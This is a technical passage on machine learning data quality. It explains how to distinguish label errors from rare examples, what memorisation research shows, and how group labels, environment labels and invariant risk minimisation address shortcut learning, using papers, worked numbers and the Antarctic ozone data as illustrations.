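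Success on other tasks is also evidence, if those tasks required the same kind of choice. A model that has repeatedly used shape to name animals will probably do so for vehicles too, but that record is no help to the fabric sorter. High held-out accuracy and agreement between seeds add little, because a shortcut can produce both. If the developer cannot obtain any cases that separate the rules, relying on the default is a guess, and the developer should decide whether to make it based on the harm a wrong guess could do.

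When a learner's default bias fails, the errors are usually concentrated in particular kinds of case. Suppose the wanted rule is "square", the model has learned "red", and 2% of the items in deployment are red circles, while the rest are like those in training. The model is 98% accurate, and every error is a red circle. It is confident about each one, and retraining may well give the same result. The 2% error rate may look like ordinary noise, but random errors would be spread over all kinds of item. A developer should therefore sort the errors by kind of case and check whether some simpler rule predicts both the model's wrong answers and its right ones.

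## Decide whether an outlier is an error or a rare case

Sorting a model's errors by kind of case assumes that the recorded labels are right. Suppose the dataset of a thousand red squares and blue circles includes a single red circle labelled 0. If the label is correct, it rules out "red" and "red or square", which makes the red circle the most informative item in the dataset. If someone mistyped the label, it leads the learner to reject a rule that may be right.

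An outlier is an example that fits badly with the rest of the data, whatever the reason. It is a label error if its label is wrong for the intended use, and a rare example if its label is right and it belongs to an uncommon kind of case. The same outlier can be either, depending on the use. For example, a red circle labelled 0 is an error for the customer who sorts by paint but a correct, rare example for the one who sorts by mould.

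### Why the example alone cannot decide

The same odd example may be more likely to be an error in one dataset and a rare case in another, depending on how accurate the labels are. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 examples in a dataset have wrong labels, that another 50 are of a rare kind, and that only these 250 look odd to a model, all equally so. An odd example then has an 80% chance of being an error. If more careful labelling had left only 10 wrong labels, there would be 60 odd examples and the chance would be about 17%.

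In general, let *e* be the share of examples with wrong labels and *r* the share of rare ones, and let $s_e$ and $s_r$ be the fractions of each that a detection method flags as odd. Then

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{e\,s_e}{e\,s_e+r\,s_r}$$

A better method can improve $s_e$ and $s_r$, but it can't change how many labels are wrong. Suppose a method flags 90% of errors and 10% of rare examples. If 2% of labels are wrong, about 97% of the flagged examples are errors. If 0.1% are wrong, only about 64% are, so if a developer deleted everything flagged, about a third of the deleted examples would be correct rare cases.

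The rates have to come from somewhere other than the example. An expert who checks 1,000 examples at random will find about 20 wrong labels if the rate is 2% and about one if it is 0.1%, enough to tell the two rates apart. Checking a random 50 of the flagged examples usually takes less work. If 40 of them are errors, then about 80% of all the flagged examples are errors, give or take 11 percentage points. This estimate applies only to that dataset and flagging method.

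### Why learners have to memorise some single examples

Deep networks often reach 95% to 100% accuracy on their training data, including examples with wrong labels, though textbooks traditionally treat fitting outliers as a fault. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a model must fit outliers to achieve good accuracy whenever the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together common. Bird photographs, for example, cover many species, each in many settings.

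He assumes that a learner cannot label a kind of case reliably until it has seen an example of it. A dataset of *n* examples will contain many kinds exactly once. Some of these make up about one case in *n* and are likely to come up again, while others are so rare that they almost never will. The learner cannot tell from a single example whether its kind is likely to recur.

Suppose 100 kinds of case each make up one in a thousand cases, another 100,000 kinds each make up one in a million, and the remaining cases are of common kinds. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 37 of the first group exactly once and about 100 of the second. A learner that memorises all 137 single examples will get about 3.7% more of its future cases right than one that ignores them. Almost all of that gain comes from the 37, but memorising the other 100 does no harm.

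Feldman proves that each single example a learner fails to fit adds, on average, at least this much to its error:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a kind of case. Since a kind appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, the formula gives the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. In the invented example, this is about 0.27/*n*. Feldman also calculates it for 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and gets about 0.47/*n*. About 17% of the examples would then be the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that did not fit those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

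Wrong labels weaken this argument but do not refute it. Feldman multiplies the added error from not fitting a single example by κ, the margin by which its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. With two possible labels, if the recorded one is right 83% of the time, κ is 0.66 and memorising it still helps, but if it is right only 20% of the time, memorising it does not help. Memorising a wrong label on a common kind of case can only do harm, because plenty of other examples show the right answer.

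This suggests checking the input and the label separately. An input unlike anything else in the dataset is about as likely to be mislabelled as any other, or somewhat more likely, since people find unusual things harder to label. If the input looks like hundreds of others and only the label differs, the label is much more likely to be wrong. Outliers are difficult to judge when the model fails to detect what is unusual about the input and so treats it as ordinary.

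Keeping a rare example in the data is not enough if the model is too simple to fit it. *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with film reviews scored by the number of positive phrases minus negative ones. Positive reviews score high and most negative reviews score low, but a few negative reviews praise a film's promise at length before condemning it, and these score highest. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it classifies these reviews as positive. If they make up 10% of negative reviews, and half of all reviews are negative, its error rate cannot fall much below 5%, however well separated the groups are. A classifier that can give the rare group its own region can reduce the error rate to close to zero.

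### Measuring memorisation and influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail argument on real photographs. Let *S* be the training set, and let *h* be a model that algorithm *A* produces from it. The memorisation score of training example *i* is the change in the chance of getting that example right when the example is in the training set:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

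If models get the red circle right 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.85. An ordinary red square scores about 0, because the other red squares already determine its label. The influence of example *i* on test example *j* is the same difference measured on the test example:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

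For a dataset of 50,000 examples, leaving out one at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the networks had trained on any given example and 30% had not, so they could estimate every score from the same networks. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

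About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised examples therefore helped test accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though some were plainly wrong.

The influence scores give more direct evidence. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph clearly raised accuracy on a particular test photograph. Of the 888 test photographs in these pairs, 774 depended on only one training photograph. When they removed the training photographs in the pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000), overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test photographs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

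Part of this benefit comes from how people assembled the dataset. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same photo session, and a deployed model may never receive inputs that match its training data so closely. But more than 80% of the influence scores were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs, as the long-tail argument predicts.

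Neither score alone separates errors from rare examples. Feldman and Zhang found unusual photographs mixed with ambiguous and mislabelled ones among the most memorised. A high influence is better evidence that a label is right, because the example has helped the model predict a test label, but only if someone has checked that test label. If the same annotator made the same mistake in the training and test sets, one error would appear to support the other. A low influence proves little, since the test set may contain no examples of that rare kind.

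The scores also take a lot of computation. To reduce it, Feldman and Zhang kept one trained network's internal features fixed and retrained only its last layer, which was 720 times faster. They found 38 memorised examples in CIFAR-100 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed features already encoded the memorised labels, so a developer who uses this shortcut will miss nearly all the outliers.

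### Methods that try to separate the two

**Consistency scores.** Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*, score an example by how often networks get its label right after training on random samples that exclude it:

$$C(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\Pr(\hat y=y\mid D,x)\right]$$

*D* is the random training sample and $\hat y$ is the network's answer. For networks that fit all their training data, this score is about one minus the memorisation score. Computing it requires training about 2,000 networks for each sample size, but the number of errors on an example during a single training run has a correlation of 0.86 with the full score.

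Mislabelled, ambiguous and rare examples can all have low scores. Jiang and colleagues compare such examples to irregular English verbs. A learner that has seen mostly regular verbs would predict "goed" for the past tense of "go". A filter that deleted low-scoring examples would therefore remove the correct "went", along with any other rare case whose label does not follow from the common ones.

**Confident learning**, a method from Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang, finds individual label errors and estimates how common they are. A model predicts class probabilities for examples it did not train on. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. If the model gives a mushroom labelled edible a probability of being poisonous that is above the "poisonous" threshold, the method counts the mushroom as probably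 poisonous. Adding up these counts gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse each pair of classes.

When Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ten widely used test sets in 2021, crowd workers confirmed only about half of the errors it had flagged. The estimated rates depend on the model's predictions being mostly right, so they are not an independent check, as an expert's review would be. The method will delete rare examples that the model confidently gets wrong, such as a correctly labelled red circle if the model has learned "red".

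**Targeted augmentation.** In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that more information should help a network learn a rare example but not a mislabelled one. From the fourth pass through the data, they added flipped and shifted copies of only the 20% of examples whose recorded labels had the lowest predicted probability. They then tracked how each example's rank changed. They tested this on photographs, of which 20% had shuffled labels and 20% were atypical.

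Without augmentation, the two groups ended up overlapping so much that the rankings could not separate them. Augmenting everything pulled them apart for most of training, and targeted augmentation kept them apart until the end. D'souza and colleagues show this in plots and give no detection rate, so it is hard to compare with other methods. Its effect on test accuracy was mixed:

| Dataset | No augmentation | All examples | Least probable 20% |
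|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, atypical by frequency | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, atypical by consistency score | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, atypical by frequency | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100, atypical by consistency score | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

In the frequency versions, the "atypical" examples were only mildly rare. They were ordinary photographs that appeared once in the dataset, while the typical ones appeared twice. The method would probably delete rare cases that flipping and shifting do not make easier to learn, such as a mushroom with an unusual gill colour.

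**Second-split forgetting.** In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the training set in half. They train a network on the first half until it gets every example right, then train it on the second half alone and record when it starts getting each first-half example wrong. The network soon forgets a mislabelled example. If a photo of a cat is labelled "dog", the second half contains many similar cats with the right label, so the network changes its answer. A rare example has little in common with anything in the second half, so the network forgets it slowly.

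They tested the method by changing 10% of labels at random. The table gives the probability that each measure ranks a random wrong label as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Time to learn | Accuracy over first half of training | Time to forget | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
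| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

In Maini and colleagues' own results, forgetting time does not beat the alternatives on every dataset, although they say it does. Accuracy over the first half of training did better on CIFAR-100, and a measure of the network's confidence scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, at 0.947. The combined measure did best or tied for best on all five of their datasets.

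They also found real errors when they trained BERT on film reviews. The first sentences it forgot included "Lacks depth", labelled "positive". In a dataset with groups of very different sizes, the time a network took to learn an example depended strongly on the size of its group, but the time it took to forget one depended little on it. Many of the examples that were slowest to learn were useful rare cases, so deleting them hurt accuracy more than deleting examples at random. Deleting the examples that the network forgot first did less harm than random deletion, and improved accuracy when many labels were wrong.

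But the method can also flag the rare cases that a developer most needs to keep. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first examples it forgot included correctly labelled horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones. The network had been relying on the background, and the second half of the data, which was full of aeroplanes in the sky, taught it to call a horse against the sky an aeroplane. Maini and colleagues present the method as a way to discover shortcuts, and it works if someone looks at the flagged pictures. A developer who deleted those pictures automatically would remove the examples that show the shortcut is wrong.

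The results also depend on the learning rate for the second half. The network may forget nothing if the rate is very low and everything if it is very high. Random label changes are also easier to detect than many real mistakes. If annotators consistently confuse two species of mushroom, both halves contain the same error, so training on the second half is unlikely to make the network forget it.

### When most of the data are suspect

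All four methods rely on most of the similar examples being right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a learner can do when this may not hold. It assumes that a fraction α of the data comes from the source of interest and that the rest could be anything, including data chosen by an opponent to mislead the learner.

When only half the data are good (α = 1/2), the data may support two answers equally well. Suppose 500 temperature readings cluster around 10 degrees and 500 around 20, with the same spread. One cluster comes from working thermometers and the other from broken ones, but nothing in the readings shows which is which. A learner can still report that the answer is about 10 or about 20. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to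 the truth. They show that this is often possible even when α is far below one half. Bad data that resemble the good data can shift an answer only slightly, and bad data that differ a lot form a separate cluster, which adds another answer to the list.

The guarantee weakens as α, the share of good data, shrinks. When the task is to estimate a mean, the error of the best answer on the list grows roughly as $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where σ measures the spread of the good data. If α is 1%, the error is roughly ten times σ, ignoring constant factors.

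The learner can then choose from the list using a few trusted examples, which are certain to come from the right source. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model. Choosing among *m* answers takes a number of trusted examples proportional to log *m*. In the thermometer example, one reading from a checked instrument would usually be enough. The four candidate rules for the red squares also form a list, and trusted labels for a red circle and a blue square are enough to pick out the right one. The developer has to select those two items deliberately, because random trusted examples may include none that the rules label differently.

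This limit applies to the outliers themselves, even though most datasets have far more good labels than bad. In the first base-rate example, 98% of all labels were right, but only 20% of the labels on odd examples were. A learner that takes a majority vote among the odd examples may adopt the errors as its rule.

Developers of large language models face this problem too, and people can read only a tiny share of the documents. A filter that drops text to which a small language model assigns low probability removes garbled pages, but also correct text in an uncommon dialect or notation. Having a small checked collection and a huge unchecked one is close to the semi-verified model, but the theory does not yet guarantee much precision. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could return only lists of rough estimates, and that a learner choosing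 from such a list inherits its error however good the trusted examples are. It also notes that the best way to combine the two kinds of data remained an open question even in the semi-verified case.

### The ozone readings that nobody deleted

In 1985, British scientists reported a sharp fall in ozone over Antarctica each spring. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, and many accounts attribute NASA's failure to report the fall earlier to a filtering mistake. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists had programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low values only when they went back to the full record.

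Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two of the scientists who worked on the satellite data, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. In their account, the software estimated total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone overhead. It could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them as suspect but kept them.

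The readings from October 1983 produced many flags. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't see them until June 1984, or August according to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Bhartia and McPeters say the team noticed the problem within hours. The team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design lifetime, but soon ruled that out. Readings from the rest of the world were normal, which also counted against a general fault.

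The NASA team then compared the satellite's values with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which they had long trusted. The station had wrongly recorded about 300 units, a normal value and roughly twice the satellite's, apparently because its operators had misread the instrument. The operators later withdrew the data. Correct readings from the station in October 1984 confirmed the satellite's values, and in December the NASA team submitted a summary for a conference the following August. The British paper appeared in May 1985, before the conference.

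Some of this is still in dispute. Joseph Farman, who led the British work, said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and no one was looking. His remark comes from an oral history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in the more favourable account, but the conference summary supports their claim that they found the low values before the British paper came out, and Farman agreed that NASA had not deleted the data.

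The range of the standard profiles came from past measurements, so the first truly new values were bound to fall outside it, and the filter was right to send them to people. The delay came from an error in a trusted example, and the semi-verified model assumes that trusted examples are correct. A second independent check would have helped, and one existed. In October 1983, one of Farman's colleagues wrote to NASA about readings of around 200 units at a British station and asked whether satellites could confirm them. The letter went to a different NASA centre, and there is no record that the satellite team saw it.

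### Keep, relabel, ask or collect

How to treat an outlier depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do in the stated use, as well as on the chance that the outlier is an error. For example, suppose two odd records in the mushroom eater's dataset each have an 80% chance of being wrong. One labels a mushroom "poisonous" though it resembles edible ones, and the other labels a mushroom "edible" though it resembles poisonous ones. The table gives the eater's expected loss on each later mushroom of the same kind, using the earlier losses of 1,000 for eating a poisonous mushroom and 5 for discarding an edible one.

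| Record | Keep the label | Reverse the label |
|---|---|---|
| "poisonous", looks edible | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 |
| "edible", looks poisonous | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

The eater should keep the first label and reverse the second, although both are equally likely to be wrong. The cataloguer, for whom all mistakes are equally bad, should reverse both. Deleting a record usually has the same effect as reversing its label, because the model then relies on the rest of the data.

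The table also shows when to pay an expert. Even if the eater makes the better choice about the first record, it loses 4 on each later mushroom of that kind. If it expects to find ten of them, a reliable answer about the first record is worth 40, and one about the second is worth 10. Asking about either record isn't worthwhile if the eater will never find that kind again.

| What the developer finds | What to do |
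|---|---|
| An ordinary input whose label contradicts many near-identical examples | Relabel it, after an expert has checked a random sample of such cases |
| An unusual input with no other sign of a mistake | Keep it |
| An outlier that contradicts a suspected shortcut, such as a horse against the sky | Send it to an expert before any filter can remove it |
| A confirmed rare example of a kind that will recur and is costly to get wrong | Keep it and collect more of the same kind |
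| A record that does not contain enough for an expert to judge | Collect a fuller record, and choose the cheaper mistake until it arrives |
| A sudden cluster of outliers from one place or period | Suspend automatic deletion and compare with at least two independent sources |

More examples are often worth collecting even after an expert has confirmed that a rare one is not an error. A single poisonous mushroom with a ring on its stem doesn't show whether the warning sign is the ring, the colour or where it grew.

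The developer should store the original label next to any correction, so that a customer with a different use can restore it. Someone should also check each month how many records the filter flagged, because a jump may be the first sign that the source has begun to produce a new kind of case. Farman complained that NASA's software gave no such report.

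## Add labels that say where examples came from and what may change

If nearly all the horses in a dataset stand on grass, a network may learn to recognise horses by their background, and keeping one correctly labelled horse against the sky will not prevent this. The developer can do more by recording extra information about every picture, such as its background or where it was taken. The training procedure uses this information to reject rules that fit the labels for the wrong reason. The model does not have to predict the information and usually does not need it in deployment.

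| What the developer adds | What it can rule out | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels: a note of a suspected shortcut feature, such as the background | Rules that do badly on some combination of that feature and the label | Someone must suspect the feature and annotate it | Nobody suspected the real shortcut, or a combination has no examples |
| Environment labels: a note of the source, place or time | Rules that are more reliable in some sources than in others | Little, if the records already contain them | There are too few sources, or the shortcut works equally well in all of them |
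| Matched pairs: two inputs that differ in one respect | Rules that respond to a difference they should ignore, or ignore one that matters | Someone must make or find the second input | The two inputs also differ in some other way |
| Relevance marks: an outline of the part of the input that matters | Rules that use anything outside the outline | Someone must mark every input | The shortcut lies inside the outline |

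### Group labels and the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a set of pictures called Waterbirds to study shortcuts of this kind. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training pictures right but misclassifies every waterbird on land.

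The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group *g*. Suppose a rule based on the bird's shape is wrong 10% of the time in every group. Its average error is twice that of the background rule, but its error in the worst group is 10% instead of 100%, so it scores better under group DRO. The 10% limit also holds if the groups become more or less common, because no mixture of groups can have a higher error rate than its worst group. During training, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high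 losses, and updates the model more strongly on examples from those groups.

This did not work well at first, because large networks can fit every training example. Once the training loss is close to zero in all four groups, the new objective has no worse group left to improve. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more than usual or by ending training early.

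The next table gives the accuracy in the worst group after tuning, with the average accuracy in brackets. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the collection. In MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset used to fine-tune the hundred copies of BERT, a model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut to the answer "contradiction".

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
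|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Most of the gain on the two image datasets came from just showing the network rare groups more often. Group DRO did better on all three datasets but lowered average accuracy, which assumes the same mix of groups as in training. If a developer expects that mix in deployment and considers all errors equally bad, the ordinary Waterbirds network is the better choice, because it is wrong 3.0% of the time instead of 6.5%.

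Sagawa and colleagues also chose settings for Waterbirds using a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Few developers have such a set, but Sagawa and colleagues could balance theirs because they had made the pictures themselves. They acknowledge that tuning would be noisier with a skewed validation set.

The group labels need not be exact. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant features, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. But every extra two-valued feature doubles the number of groups, so 20 features and two labels would make over two million, most of them empty. Group labels don't help with an empty group, so they could not settle the red squares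 example, which contains no red circles.

### Environment labels and invariant risk minimisation

An environment label identifies the source, place or time an example came from. For medical data, this could be the hospital's name, which is often already in the record. Using it does not require anyone to guess which feature is the shortcut. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed using several datasets with different biases to find a pattern that holds in all of them.

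Suppose two factories supply items of both colours and shapes, and half of the items are labelled 1. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both factories. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If the factories supply equal numbers of items, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time overall, so ordinary training will rely mostly on colour. A learner that knows which factory each item came from can detect that colour's reliability differs between them.

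Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, splits the model into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier β that turns them into an answer. It looks for the pair with the lowest average risk, subject to the condition that β is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment *e*:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R^e(\Phi,\beta')\;\text{ for every } e$$

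If Φ extracts only colour, the best classifier gives a red item an 80% chance of having the label 1 in the first factory and a 90% chance in the second. No single β is best in both, so the condition rules colour out. If Φ extracts only shape, the best estimate for a square is 75% in both factories, and the condition holds. This is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version minimises the average risk plus a penalty:

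$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\left[R^e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi,\beta)\rVert^2\right]$$

The gradient in the penalty is zero when no small change to β would lower the risk in that environment. With only one environment, a model that relies on colour meets this condition as easily as one that relies on shape, because there is no other environment to compare with.

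### How many environments are enough

Two environments can still be too few. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) models data as having stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to it can differ between sources. The paper proves that if the features combine linearly, IRM reliably finds the stable ones only when there are more environments than environmental features.

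Their counterexample combines several unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose colour and size each give a numerical reading with the same random variation everywhere. Among items labelled 1, colour averages 3 and size averages 1 in the first factory, while colour averages 1 and size averages 3 in the second. For items labelled 0, the averages are the negatives of these. Each reading is more informative in one factory than in the other, but in both factories their sum averages 4 for items labelled 1 and −4 for items labelled 0. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum satisfies the IRM condition. Adding it to the stable features lowers the training risk, so IRM will use it. In a new factory where the averages for items labelled 1 are −1 and −3, the sum will nearly always indicate the wrong label.

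A third factory in the training data, with averages of 2 and 3, would have exposed the problem. The sum averages 5 there, and no other weighting of the two readings would satisfy the condition in all three factories. But photographs may have hundreds of features that vary with their source, and few datasets come from hundreds of hospitals.

If the features combine in a non-linear way, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs like those in training, and otherwise behaves like an ordinarily trained model. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the theorem's constant, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four in a million training inputs, so its penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, it uses the shortcuts on almost every input. A low penalty therefore does not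 guarantee a good predictor, though the proof does not show that training would find this one. They add that if the training environments covered everything the model might be used on, ordinary training should do about as well as training with the penalty.

The practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) has its own faults. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee in the original IRM paper covers linear models trained on sufficiently diverse environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the linear form of IRM can fail on problems with only two features, even when two environments contain enough information to find the stable feature. In such cases, it can generalise worse than ordinary training.

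Environment labels are still worth keeping because they allow a simple test that does not depend on IRM. A developer with data from ten hospitals can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each hospital. A large drop in accuracy on the held-out hospital shows that the model depends on something that differs between hospitals. A small drop is weaker evidence that the model will work at a new hospital, since the data from all ten may share a shortcut that the new hospital's data lacks.

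### Why the environments cannot come from the data alone

When a dataset has no environment labels, an algorithm cannot work out the environments from the inputs and labels without further assumptions. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this. The paper describes two processes for producing the data, each with two equally common environments. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label. Shape is stable in the first process, as in the two factories above, and colour is stable in the second.

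| | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| Process 1, second environment | 75% | 90% |
| **Process 1, pooled** | **75%** | **85%** |
| Process 2, first environment | 80% | 85% |
| Process 2, second environment | 70% | 85% |
| **Process 2, pooled** | **75%** | **85%** |

Each combination of features and label also has the same frequency under both processes once the environments are pooled. For example, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases under each process. A learner that has only the pooled data therefore cannot tell the two processes apart, so it cannot find the stable feature in both. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pooled data a process of this kind can produce, another process produces the same data but has different stable features.

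They confirmed this with coloured handwritten digits, using a version of the dataset for each process. At test time, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Two of the methods they tried are meant to work without environment labels. EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then uses it to divide the data into environments, on the assumption that the model has learned the shortcut. LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

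| Method | Has environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does as well as IRM when EIIL's assumption holds, but far worse than guessing otherwise. IRM does well on both versions. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' rule, since there are two environments and only one unstable feature. Lin and colleagues note that some other methods described as needing no group labels still use a small labelled validation set for tuning. Such methods can save a lot of annotation, but someone still has to identify the shortcut.

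### Using dates and places instead

Many records include a date or location even if nobody has divided them into environments. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, learns to divide the data by such a variable *Z*, choosing the division that makes unstable features easiest to detect. It then penalises the model for using those features. They prove that the method needs *Z* to meet two conditions:

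1. Once the stable features are known, *Z* must give no further information about the label.
2. For every unstable feature, some division based on *Z* must show its relation to the label changing.

The first condition prevents a developer from inventing *Z*. If an algorithm put all the items labelled 1 in one environment and all those labelled 0 in another, the environment would reveal the label, and even a stable feature would look unstable. Lin and colleagues show that letting an algorithm freely assign each example to an environment, as EIIL does, violates the condition in the same way.

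Knowledge of the subject helps in choosing *Z*. Lin and colleagues trained models to identify land cover, such as grassland, using satellite data from outside Africa, then tested them on data from Africa. Ordinary training was 58.3% accurate. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as *Z*, but only 62.5% with climate, because climate helps to predict what grows in a place. Giving the climate data to an ordinary model as extra inputs lowered its accuracy to 54.8%.

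They also used CelebA to compare methods with and without labels for the shortcut. The task was to recognise smiles, and the shortcut was gender. The table shows accuracy under the least favourable test conditions.

| Method | Extra information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 47.6% |
| EIIL | none | 50.5% |
| ZIN | one annotation, "young" or similar | 47.6% |
| ZIN | seven annotations, none of them gender | 67.3% |
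| Group DRO | gender | 58.1% |
| IRM | gender | 75.0% |

More annotations helped even though none labelled the shortcut. But having the right labels does not guarantee that a method will use them well. Group DRO had the gender labels and still did worse than ZIN with seven annotations, possibly because its results depend so strongly on regularisation.

### Separating factors without labels

Some researchers hoped to avoid the choice of shortcut by first learning a disentangled representation, which has a separate number for each factor that varies in the pictures, such as size, colour and position. A developer could then keep the numbers that matter and drop the rest. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled pictures alone cannot determine the factors.

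The proof constructs a second set of factors that mixes up the first but produces exactly the same pictures. Suppose two factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

*u* and *v* are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A program that draws pictures from size and brightness can be rewritten to use *u* and *v* and still produce the same collection of pictures. But changing size alone changes both *u* and *v*, so a representation that separates one pair of factors must mix up the other. Locatello and colleagues prove that a mixture like this exists for any two or more independent continuous factors, whatever their distributions.

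The same thing happens with the squares and circles if all four kinds of item are equally common. Colour and shape then vary independently, but so do colour and "matching", the grue-like property of being a red square or a blue circle. You can't tell from unlabelled items alone whether the second factor is shape or matching.

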